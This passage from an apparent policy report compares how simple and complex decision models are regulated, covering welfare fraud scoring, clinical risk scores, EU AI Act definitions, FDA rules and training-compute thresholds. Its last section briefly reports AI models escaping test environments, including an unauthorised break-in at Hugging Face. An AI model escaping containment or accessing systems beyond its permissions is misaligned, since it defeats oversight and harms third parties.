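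Complexity did cause some problems that DUO's table could not have had. Age was the most important input in Rotterdam, but the training data included only 52 people under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. The model also used a language code of 0 that the city could not explain, and people with that code were over-represented in the high-risk group. Someone who writes a points table by hand has to decide how many points an unexplained code deserves, but a machine learning program can use the code without anyone making that decision.

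The model was harder to investigate too. Lighthouse needed almost two years to get the materials, and it could not test every combination of 315 inputs. It never received the results of past investigations, so it could not check whether high-scoring groups broke the rules more often.

Even so, Rotterdam stopped using its model after about four years, while DUO used its model for 11. The city had written code to test whether the model selected too many people from certain groups, but admitted that it had never run the code. Through other internal tests, it eventually found bias that it could not remove.

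*Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) describes how Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes. Smart Check, the model in the register entry, was meant to choose which welfare applications to investigate. It used an "explainable boosting machine", which learns a separate curve for each input and adds the results, so staff can see what each input contributed. The city limited the model to 15 inputs and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

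The first version was still biased. In tests in May 2022, it was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also tested its caseworkers, which few agencies do, and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The developers then changed how much weight the training data gave to past cases from each group, and the difference by nationality disappeared. From April to July 2023 the city tried the model on real applications, with staff checking every case it flagged. The model still showed some biases, now including one against women, and Pulitzer Center reports that the city scrapped the system.

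Smart Check was unfair even though it was readable, fairly small and under human supervision. Amsterdam discovered the bias by counting how many people in each group the model wrongly flagged, a test that works on any type of model. Because the city ran this test before and during a short pilot, far fewer people were exposed to bias than in Rotterdam or at DUO.

The city's Participation Council, whose members include welfare recipients and their advocates, did not object mainly to complexity either. The council persuaded the city to remove some inputs, but still wanted it to abandon the project. It argued that scoring every applicant was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

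### Rudin's case for models that people can read

Supporters of simple models also argue that people can find the faults in a model they can read. Rudin makes this argument most fully. She objects to using "black box" models for high-stakes decisions, and she counts a model as a black box if it is too complicated for anyone to understand or if a company keeps it secret.

She believes that an interpretable model can nearly always be as accurate as a black box when the data consist of meaningful measurements. If so, patients and defendants gain nothing from the black box to make up for its opacity. In her work on failures in New York City's electrical grid, the accuracy of different algorithms varied by at most 1%. Reading the models, noticing errors in the data and correcting them produced much larger gains.

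She argues that software that explains a black box does not solve the problem. Such software usually builds a second, simpler model that imitates the first. If the two agree 90% of the time, the explanation is wrong in the other 10% of cases, and the user cannot tell which ones.

Opacity also makes it harder to combine a score with other information. The COMPAS score does not reflect how serious the current charge is, so a judge is supposed to consider that separately. A judge who assumes the score already reflects the seriousness of the charge will give it too little weight.

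Rudin proposes banning black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions when an interpretable model performs equally well. A weaker version would only require the seller to report how well interpretable models do on the same task. Either rule might have changed the market for COMPAS, but neither would have affected income averaging, the kidney equation or DUO's profile, which were already about as interpretable as a model can be.

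### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The pneumonia project of the 1990s shows the benefits of a readable model. Researchers wanted to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could safely treat at home. One method they tested produced explicit rules, including one that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia.

Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than other patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment there was very effective. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld that treatment from people who badly needed it.

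Caruana and colleagues explain that the neural network had almost certainly learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they worried about what other patterns the network had learned that they could not see. For instance, it might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk, if pregnant patients also received especially intensive care. They chose logistic regression instead, although it was less accurate.

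The regression had made the same mistake about asthma. Its simplicity did not prevent the error, but it meant the researchers could find the weight for asthma and change it from negative to zero or positive.

Very simple models can also hide a problem by leaving it out. Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, the same general type as Smart Check, to the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. A doctor could view each of its 56 terms as a graph. The model contained the asthma error and also gave suspiciously low risks for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* notes that the old rule-based system had no rules about chest pain or heart disease, so nobody had realised the data had a wider problem.

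The additive model was also slightly more accurate on these patients, with an AUROC of 0.858, than a random forest (0.846) or logistic regression (0.843). This supports Rudin's claim about accuracy and shows that a model can be readable without being simple enough to calculate by hand.

Doctors caught the asthma error because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Other faults are harder to spot. For example, distance from a student's parents looks like a sensible thing for DUO to check unless the reader knows which students tend to live near home.

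### Experiments on catching a model's mistakes

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested whether seeing a model's workings helps the people who use it every day, rather than researchers who study it before release. In four experiments, 3,800 people estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression.

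In the first experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 1,250 people to five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight inputs, and with its weights either visible or hidden. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same apartments, and the four groups with a model saw the same predictions, so any difference between those four had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

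People who saw the weights of the two-input model were the best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who had the eight-input model with hidden weights. Following it more closely could have improved their estimates for ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than they were.

The last apartment tested whether participants would catch a bad prediction. It had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Participants who could see the model's weights had enough information to spot the problem, yet they corrected the prediction less than those who could not. All four groups with a model gave higher estimates than the group without one. A second experiment, with lower prices, had the same result.

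The researchers suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note saying the apartment was unusual, and the difference between people who saw the weights and people who didn't almost vanished. People who saw the weights also did better in the third experiment, where everyone had to write down their own estimate before seeing the model.

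The participants were members of the public guessing prices, and a doctor might do better with a familiar score. The experiments also tested only whether people notice one bad prediction, so they don't show whether an auditor with a week to study the model could find a bad weight. They don't contradict the pneumonia example, but they undermine the idea that a nurse or caseworker will catch a simple model's errors because its formula is on the screen. A warning about unusual cases, or a rule that staff record their own judgement before seeing the model's prediction, would probably help more.

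### When conditions change

A more recent argument for simplicity, made in *Epistemic Compression* (Lukas, 2026), is that flexible models learn short-lived patterns along with lasting ones, so they lose more accuracy than simple models when medical practice or the economy shifts. One of the paper's tests predicted deaths using data from 68,546 intensive care stays between 2008 and 2019.

| Model | AUROC on the earliest data | AUROC on the latest data | Lowest AUROC after the change |
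|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 0.954 | 0.760 | 0.740 |
| Logistic regression | 0.733 | 0.739 | 0.716 |

Lukas judges the regression better because it was more stable. But the network was still slightly more accurate on the latest patients, and its worst result was better than the regression's. A hospital choosing between them for those patients would have had reason to pick the network.

The size of the network's drop is also misleading, because some of it is ordinary overfitting. The figure of 0.954 comes from the network's training data, and a flexible model nearly always does worse on new patients, even if nothing about the hospital has changed.

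The pattern was similar for consumer loans. As the economy changed, AUROC fell by 0.039 for a large neural network and by 0.020 for boosted trees, but rose by 0.020 for a regression on eight inputs. Lukas also devised an index to predict whether simple or complex models will do better in a given field, and it agreed with the published evidence in 13 of 15 fields. Lukas describes this as exploratory, and the 15 fields exclude some, such as language modelling, where complex models clearly do better.

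Stability still has practical value. A hospital that expects an AUROC of 0.95 and gets 0.76 will have chosen the wrong alert threshold and planned for too few false alarms. That is a good reason to test a complex model on recent local patients before relying on it, and to keep testing it afterwards. Users of simple models need to do the same and act on the results, but DUO did not act on the results of its 2017 sample.

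## The EU AI Act definition and the US rules on clinical decision software

Legislators in Europe and the United States have had to decide whether a regression or a points score should be subject to the same rules as a neural network. The European Union's AI Act applies to systems that meet its definition of artificial intelligence, so a formula can fall outside the Act because of how its developers built it. American rules for medical software depend more on who uses the output, how quickly they must act and whether they can check its basis.

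### How the AI Act defines an AI system

The AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, and sets detailed duties for the makers and users of "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe two tests for whether a system is high-risk. It must first meet the Act's definition of AI. It must then either have a purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as credit scoring or assessing eligibility for public benefits, or be a product (or a safety component of one) that already needs an outside assessment under EU law. The second test depends on how the system is used, but it applies only to software that passes the first.

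Article 3(1) defines an AI system as a machine-based system that can operate "with varying levels of autonomy" and may adapt after deployment. For explicit or implicit objectives, the system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". These outputs, such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions, must be able to influence a physical or virtual environment.

Most of this definition does little to separate simple models from complex ones. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), a system has enough autonomy if a person types in the inputs and the system generates the output by itself. A spreadsheet that turns three typed numbers into a risk score would meet this condition. The condition is much weaker than deployment autonomy because it does not depend on whether anyone reviews the score.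 The definition also does not require a system to adapt.

The remaining criterion is inference. Recital 12, one of the explanatory notes at the front of the Act, excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission judges inference mainly by how developers build a system. In its view, a system infers if it derives a model from data or reasons from knowledge that experts have encoded. One of the Commission's examples of AI is a fraud detection system trained on labelled transactions.

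### Paragraphs 40 to 51 and the status of regression

The Commission published its guidelines on the definition in February 2025 and formally adopted them in July. Paragraphs 40 to 51 describe four groups of systems that fall outside the Act.

| Group outside the definition | The Commission's examples |
|---|---|
| Systems that improve mathematical optimisation | A model that speeds up a simulation of the atmosphere; software that predicts traffic to share out satellite bandwidth |
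| Basic data processing | Sorting a customer database; an ordinary spreadsheet; averaging the answers to a survey |
| Classical heuristics | A chess program that rates positions by fixed rules |
| Simple prediction systems | Forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average; predicting the mean time to resolve a support request |

Robodebt's income averaging would almost certainly be outside the Act, since it applied a fixed arithmetical rule that officials had chosen.

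Regression's status is less clear. Paragraph 42 excludes systems that improve mathematical optimisation, or that speed up or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression methods". Read literally, this excludes systems that speed up or approximate a regression, but not the regression itself. However, the paragraph's explanation fits regression too. It states that "those models" can infer but do not go beyond basic data processing, and that many years of established use can be a sign of this.

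Journalists and campaigners immediately disagreed about what the paragraph meant. On the day of publication, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers, users see guidelines on EU's definition of AI system* that the Commission had excluded systems based on logistic regression, "as requested by the financial sectors, most notably banks". This broad reading excludes regression from the definition whatever its use.

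The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, published the opposite view the next day. ICCL's *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025) argues that regression falls outside the definition only when developers use it for optimisation. The argument relies on paragraph 45, which contrasts adjustments that make a system compute more efficiently with adjustments to its "decision making models". A regression that helps to decide who receives a benefit is a decision-making model, so on this reading the Act covers it.

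ICCL also thinks the Commission has misread the recital, under which a system goes beyond basic data processing if it enables learning, reasoning or modelling. Fitting a regression is modelling in the ordinary sense of the word. And ICCL argues that a method's age should not affect whether the law covers it.

ICCL has the better textual argument. None of the examples in the optimisation group involves judging a person, and a logistic regression trained on labelled fraud cases would fit the Commission's example of an AI system. The reported lobbying and the remark about long use support the broad reading. The July text kept the passages ICCL had criticised. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

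Paragraph 49 creates a different problem by excluding every system "whose performance can be achieved via a basic statistical learning rule", even if the system technically uses machine learning. This wording depends on how well a system performs rather than its method, so a huge neural network that predicts no better than an average would be outside the Act. A company could therefore avoid the Act by selling a complex model that performs poorly. If a two-input linear model counted as a basic rule, COMPAS might be outside too, because Dressel and Farid found such a model nearly as accurate. The Commission is very unlikely to have intended these results. Its examples are simple baselines such as averages, which suggests a narrow exclusion, and it warns against applying the definition mechanically.

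### The banks' case and the 2026 draft guidelines

Banks have a reasonable complaint about duplicate rules. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2026), lenders use algorithms to monitor fraud and credit exposure, and for the internal ratings-based approach, in which a bank estimates its borrowers' risk of default to work out how much capital it must hold. The law already regulates these models strictly, and the firm describes adding the AI Act to those rules as a key challenge for the sector.

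This argument supports exempting supervised banks, or letting them satisfy both sets of rules with one set of documents. It only weakly supports exempting regression, because a welfare office that uses the same method has no banking supervisor, and capital rules exist mainly to keep banks solvent, not to ensure that applicants are treated fairly.

Under the draft guidelines on high-risk systems, published in May 2026, a credit score can be a number, a ranking or a label, and it does not matter what the lender later uses it for, according to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026). Personalised marketing offers are outside the category. William Fry's *High-risk AI in financial services* says the same part of Annex III also covers access to essential public services and benefits.

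But the draft does not settle whether a regression is AI. The European Commission refers readers to its 2025 guidelines for that question. A bank or benefits agency that scores applicants with a 20-term logistic regression can learn from the draft that this use is high-risk, but not whether its model is an AI system.

### The DUO profile under both readings

DUO's profile scored students on education, age and distance from their parents to decide whom to check for grant fraud. The table compares it with two other models for choosing whom to investigate, assuming all three have a purpose listed in Annex III.

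| Model | If all regression is outside the Act | If only regression used for optimisation is outside |
|---|---|---|
| DUO's lookup table | Probably outside | Probably outside |
| A logistic regression on the same three criteria | Outside | Inside, and high-risk |
| Rotterdam's 500 boosted trees | Inside, and high-risk | Inside, and high-risk |

DUO's table is probably outside the definition on both readings because people chose the criteria and wrote down the points, but this is uncertain because the weights came from DUO's 2010 study. The recital excludes only rules that people "solely" defined, and the Commission limits the category of basic data processing to systems with no learning, reasoning or modelling at any stage. If DUO's staff calculated the weights statistically, a court might find that the profile was a model derived from data. The formulas are lost, so nobody could now prove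 whether they did.

Suppose DUO had instead fitted a logistic regression to past home visits, each labelled as misuse or no misuse. On ICCL's reading, this model would be an AI system, and the Act lists assessing eligibility for public benefits as a high-risk use. Article 6(3) exempts some systems that only do preparatory work for a human decision, but DUO would have struggled to rely on this exemption. According to ADVANT Nctm's *The Commission's new guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, it does not apply to profiling. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) explains that sorting people by age or sex is not always profiling, but predicting or judging something about them is, so a fraud score would count as profiling.

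DUO could not have avoided the high-risk classification by involving caseworkers either. Arthur Cox (2026), another law firm, notes that under the draft guidelines human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk, because it does not change the system's purpose. This is sensible, since DUO's caseworkers made the bias worse.

Under ICCL's reading, whether the Act applies still depends on where the numbers came from. Two agencies could have identical points tables, one agreed on by a committee and the other produced by an analyst who fitted a regression and rounded the weights. Both agencies would visit the same students, but only the second would have duties under the Act.

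This distinction has some merit. People can ask a committee why it gave 120 points to one group, whereas a model fitted to data can contain patterns that nobody chose, such as the unexplained language code in Rotterdam. The European Commission's *AI Act* web page similarly justifies special rules on the grounds that people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision, and so cannot tell whether it was unfair to someone. But this reason does not apply to DUO's profile, which was easy to read and still went wrong.

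### Later deadlines and an exemption for existing systems

In 2026 the EU postponed the high-risk rules through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The rules for the uses listed in Annex III will apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026, and those for regulated products from August 2, 2028, instead of August 2, 2027.

One reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards that companies could follow to show compliance. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. The first of the standards appeared in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

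Many existing models may never come under the rules. Mayer Brown explains that the Act will apply to a high-risk system already in service on the relevant start date only if its design later changes significantly. A lender that installs a credit model in November 2027 and doesn't change it could therefore use it indefinitely without meeting the high-risk requirements.

The European Commission states that providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not the design changes. Mayer Brown considers it unclear whether the Omnibus has also delayed this date.

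The exemption favours simple models in practice, because agencies and companies can use a short formula for decades without changing it. It also gives them a reason not to improve the formula, because after 2027 an improved version would have to comply with the Act.

### American device law and software that a clinician can check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software counts as a device if its purpose is to help diagnose or treat disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that supports clinicians' decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets the exemption. This guidance is not binding, and a software function has to meet all four of the following conditions:

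- It does not analyse medical images, signals from a laboratory instrument, or patterns such as a heart tracing or continuous glucose readings.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as symptoms or a single blood test result.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional, without replacing or directing that person's judgement.
- It lets the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

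For the fourth condition, the FDA asks developers to explain the basis for a recommendation "regardless of the complexity of the software and whether or not it is proprietary", even though a formula is easier to review than a neural network. The explanation should cover, in plain language, the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of validation studies. A simple formula with secret inputs therefore could not meet the condition. Machine learning is one of the methods a developer can describe this way, so a complex model with good documentation could meet it.

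In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using an algorithm trained on 100,000 cases. The developer discloses the software's purpose and summarizes its performance. The FDA would still regulate the software as a device, because the doctor cannot tell which inputs it uses, whether the test data were independent of the training data, or what drove a particular recommendation.

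The 2009 kidney equation would probably have met all four conditions, since it used an ordinary blood test result and a published formula. Congress assumed that a clinician who can see the basis for a recommendation will catch a bad one, but the equation's race factor remained for 12 years even though it was visible in the formula. The apartment pricing experiments give another reason to doubt that assumption.

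Only software for health professionals can qualify for the exemption. If software meant for patients calculates an insulin dose from a meal, a blood glucose reading and planned exercise, the FDA regulates it as a device, even though the calculation can be a few lines of arithmetic.

### Sepsis alerts and other urgent decisions

The agency also treats software as a device if it supports an urgent decision. It reasons that a clinician who has to act quickly has no time to review the basis for a recommendation. Urgency also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's suggestion. That bias can lead clinicians to follow bad advice, or to do nothing because no alert appeared.

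Several of the FDA's examples pair two versions of the same software.

| Software | FDA does not intend to enforce device rules | FDA regulates it as a device |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular risk from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test | Predicts future risk | Predicts risk in the next 24 hours |
| Risk of death with a lung transplant | Predicts deaths within 90 days and one year, to help plan the operation | Uses near real-time measurements to predict death during surgery or the hospital stay |
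| Choice of care for back pain | Chronic pain | Acute pain after an injury |

Both versions of the cardiovascular score could use the same method and the same number of inputs. Oversight depends on how soon someone has to act on the score. This test fits the cases in this report much better than one based on complexity, although the guidance gives no number of hours at which a decision becomes time-critical.

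The FDA's examples of software it regulates as a device include software that analyses a patient's information to detect sepsis and alert a clinician. The rules therefore cover a regression like version 1 of Epic's sepsis model as well as the boosted trees in version 2.

The FDA issued the current guidance on January 29, 2026, replacing a version from January 6. According to Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), FDA Commissioner Marty Makary presented the January 6 revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but the revision kept many existing policies. One change is that the agency will no longer enforce device rules against some software that offers a single recommendation instead of a list of options, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other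 conditions. Health Law Advisor's *Stranger Things* (2026) notes that the FDA had defended some of its stricter positions only a year earlier, when it rejected a petition against them.

The revision also moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* (2026) explains that several examples still treat urgent software as a device, and that many readers were therefore wrong to conclude it could now be exempt.

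The rules cover sepsis tools on paper, but MedCity News (2026) reports that many have operated without FDA review, as general decision support. A company called Bayesian Health received the first clearance for continuous sepsis monitoring. FDA's *510(k) Premarket Notification* (2026) record shows that the agency received the application on March 6, 2025, and cleared the product on April 30, 2026, almost 14 months later.

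Suchi Saria, the company's founder, told MedCity News that the company had worked with the FDA for years to define sepsis reliably, test the model in varied hospitals, and assess the risks of missed cases and alert fatigue. Outside researchers found fault with version 1 of Epic's model on these same points. A similar review before 2018 might have found the problems before hundreds of hospitals installed Epic's model, but it would also have delayed an alert that helped patients in MetroHealth's trial.

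### The health-IT transparency rule

A separate federal rule required disclosure about predictive tools without subjecting them to device review. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies electronic health record software. Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency* reports that certified software supports the care delivered by more than 96% of American hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians.

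Since January 2025, certified software that offers a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about the tool, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These include who built and paid for the tool, what data it was trained on, how well it performs, its known risks and how the developer will maintain it. Developers must also manage the tool's risks. The rule covers sepsis alerts and readmission scores whether they use a regression or a neural network.

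These disclosures, often called "model cards", would have filled many of the gaps that Lu and colleagues found in the documentation for Epic's models. But a hospital could have read that version 1 of the sepsis model was trained on billing codes and still not realised how much that inflated its accuracy.

ONC is now abolishing the requirement. On October 26, 2026, it finalised a rule called HTI-5, which removes 14 of its 60 certification criteria and revises seven. Pennic's *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance* (2026) reports that model cards are among the requirements the rule eliminates. Most changes take effect on December 27, 2026, 60 days after publication, and a few on January 1, 2027, according to the official text, ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026).

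Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability* lists two reasons ONC gave for proposing the change: nobody had shown that the model cards were clinically useful, and removing them matched the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The first reason would be more convincing if the agency had waited longer, because the requirement had applied for less than a year when it made the proposal in December 2025. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports a projected saving of about $1.5 billion for the whole package, not the model cards alone.

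### Section 1557 and discrimination by clinical tools

The broadest American rule is Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination in health programs on the basis of race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. In May 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services explicitly applied the ban to "patient care decision support tools". MIT News' *AI in health should be regulated, but don't forget about the algorithms* explains that this term includes non-automated tools, so the ban covers a points score on a printed card.

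Hospitals and other health providers have had to comply since May 2025, even for tools they bought from someone else. La Cava, Cohen and Aysola explain in *The future of algorithmic nondiscrimination compliance in the affordable care act* that providers must regularly monitor tools that use a protected characteristic as an input and make reasonable efforts to reduce any resulting discrimination.

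This duty covers tools like the kidney equation with its race factor, but not the cost score, because race was not an input. La Cava and colleagues use both examples to argue that the duty targets the wrong tools. The ban on discrimination still applies to the cost score, but the rule does not require the regular audits that would be most likely to reveal the score's racial bias.

They also worry that providers will avoid the work of monitoring by choosing tools that don't use protected characteristics, even when those tools are less accurate or less fair. Coots and colleagues raised a similar concern about hospitals that simply deleted race from the kidney equation.

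What counts as discrimination is also unclear when an illness is more common in one group than another. Suppose a test is used on two groups of 1,000 people, and 200 people are ill in the first group and 500 in the second. In both groups, the test has a sensitivity of 80% and wrongly flags 20% of healthy patients.

| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 160 | 400 |
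| Healthy patients flagged | 160 | 100 |
| Positive predictive value | 50% | 80% |

The test makes errors at the same rates in both groups, but a flag is much less likely to be correct in the first group. The hospital could raise the threshold for that group until flags were equally reliable in both, but it would then miss more of the group's ill patients. La Cava and colleagues note that more data cannot remove this conflict, so a developer may fear that any choice breaks the rule. They want the government to specify which errors count as discrimination.

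The rule remains in force. To repeal it, the department would have to go through a full public rulemaking process, which took nearly two years the first time. Courts have blocked only a provision on transgender patients, and nobody has challenged the part about decision tools. But the current administration can choose not to enforce the rule. Patients can also sue, but La Cava and colleagues are unsure how much private lawsuits would achieve.

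### Whether risk scores deserve the same oversight as AI

In late 2024, researchers from MIT, Boston University and the company Equality AI argued in the journal *NEJM AI* that regulators should look beyond AI. Simple scores can perpetuate bias as easily as AI can. According to MIT News, the researchers said that 65% of American physicians use clinical decision tools at least monthly, yet no regulator oversees the risk scores these tools produce. That is slightly overstated, because the FDA's policy covers scores for urgent decisions, but it is accurate for many everyday calculators.

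Isaac Kohane, the journal's editor-in-chief, agrees that these scores are easier to understand because they usually combine only a few variables. But he notes that a score is only as good as its data and the variables experts chose. He thinks a score that affects clinical decisions should be "held to the same standards" as complex AI.

The main objection is the amount of work regulation would require. Maia Hightower, the chief executive of Equality AI, who co-wrote the commentary, concedes that the number of tools built into medical records makes them hard to regulate, but still thinks regulation is necessary. In its estimate for Section 1557, the government assumed that an organisation could review all of its tools for discrimination in one hour. La Cava and colleagues reply that it took ten months to review one kidney function model with two variables.

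Small hospitals would also lack the data to do the job properly. La Cava and colleagues examined 198,823 emergency admissions over eight years at a large Boston hospital. When they grouped the admissions by sex, race, age and language together, only about 20% of the groups were large enough to reliably detect a difference between outcome rates of 40% and 50%.

Suppose a hospital group uses 300 calculators and one person needs a week to review each. The reviews would take about six years. If 1,000 hospital groups did the same, they would spend about 6,000 years of staff time, mostly on the same published formulas. Most of these reviews would probably find nothing wrong, and the staff could have spent the time caring for patients.

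This objection is strong against making every hospital review every calculator, but weaker against reviewing widely used formulas centrally. One expert team could examine all 300 calculators in the same six years and publish its findings. The team could check the target variable, the inputs and the weights, where the cost score and the kidney equation had their faults. Hospitals would still need to test some tools locally, since the accuracy of Epic's sepsis model varied so much between sites.

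A long review can also be worth the time it takes. Correcting the transplant list restored more than 50,000 years of waiting time, which would justify far more than ten months of expert work. Few calculators affect anything as valuable as a place in the kidney queue, so a regulator would need a way to find those that do.

La Cava and colleagues suggest starting with tools that affect outcomes with large documented disparities, whether or not the tools use a protected characteristic. They also recommend a standard guide to compliance, with lighter audits for hospitals that have less money and fewer staff.

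## Training-compute thresholds for the largest models

A regulator cannot review every hospital calculator in depth, let alone every model that agencies and companies use, so it needs a quick way to decide which ones to review. Supporters of complexity triggers would start with the most elaborate models, because other people can check a short formula themselves.

There are good arguments for training-compute thresholds. Nobody can find a fault in a large neural network by reading its weights, whereas an auditor can read all of DUO's scoring rules. A complex model can also pick up patterns that nobody chose, as Rotterdam's did. A general-purpose model can write, program and answer questions on almost any subject, so it has no single use that a legislator could list. A law that covers only listed uses may therefore apply to it too late or never.

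The rules for the largest AI models are the purest example of a complexity trigger now in law. They measure complexity by training compute.

### What training compute measures

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train a model. Developers of language models usually estimate it with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

A token is a word or part of a word in the training text. For each token, the computer performs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to work out how to correct it. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 8 trillion tokens therefore takes about 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (8 × 10¹²) = 9.6 × 10²⁴ operations, just under the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵.

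A regression needs far less. The standard way to fit one is to go through the data several times, and each pass takes roughly as many operations as the number of records multiplied by the square of the number of inputs. Suppose a developer fits a logistic regression with 80 inputs to 405,000 records, the number of encounters Epic used for the first version of its sepsis model. Five passes take:

5 × 405,000 × 80² = 1.3 × 10¹⁰ operations

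The compute used to fit the regression is about 15 orders of magnitude below the EU threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A computer that fitted the regression in one second would need about 24 million years to reach that threshold. Even a threshold a million times lower would be almost a billion times too high to cover this model. Robodebt's income averaging involved no training.

Rotterdam's 500 boosted trees would also fall far below the threshold, although they were much harder to inspect than DUO's table. The argument about opacity therefore supports a rule based on opacity, but a compute threshold needs a separate justification.

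### The thresholds in force

| | EU AI Act | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁶ operations |
| Status | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | In effect since January 2026 | Signed in December 2025, takes effect in January 2027 |
| Main duties | Test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents within 15 days | Similar to California's, but with 72 hours to report an incident |
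| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk" unless its provider persuades the European Commission otherwise. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act combine compute with company size, and their most demanding duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

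The EU's AI Office is the part of the Commission that supervises these models. It sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after enforcement began, and asked providers of models with systemic risk additional questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate a model before release and restrict access to it. But the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026).

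Legislators wrote these thresholds for harms very different from those of the six systems. California's law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also be one of the kinds the law lists, such as expert help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's control. Robodebt's refunded and cancelled debts totalled more than $1 billion, but the law doesn't list errors like its division of annual income by 26. The EU defines systemic risk more broadly and includes harm to fundamental rights, but its definition covers only risks specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

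### The case for compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler defend these rules most fully in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024). They argue that a regulator needs a measure it can apply early and cheaply, and that compute is the best one available. A developer has to plan and pay for the computers it uses in a training run, so it knows in advance roughly how many operations the run will take. Outsiders can check the figure against the developer's hardware. Testing what a model can do is more informative, but it requires a finished model and experts who know what to test for.

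Compute also correlates with general capability. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) attributes progress in machine intelligence, at a high level, to increasing computing power, and thinks that better algorithms tend to come from organisations with more of it. He is the chief scientist of OpenAI, which has spent years acting on this belief, so he has long experience of the relationship but also an incentive to believe in it.

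A high threshold also spares small developers, such as a university department or start-up training a small model, from having to file anything. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations costs at least millions of dollars, and a company that can afford this can also afford to test the model.

Training compute is meant only to select models for closer scrutiny. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) distinguishes between a model's compute, its capabilities, and its risk, meaning the likelihood and severity of the harm it might cause. Compute is the easiest of the three to measure but the furthest removed from harm. The paper therefore opposes using it directly to make high-stakes decisions, such as whether a company may release a model. The European and Californian laws are mostly consistent with this position, since exceeding the threshold obliges a developer to test and report but does not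 ban anything.

### Incidents that required capable models

Some harms are impossible without a capable model. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models, acting on their own and from outside their test environment, had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) reports that Brando Benifei, who led work on the AI Act in the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post. In September OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, escaped from a restricted training environment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company said the pause had "a real competitive cost".

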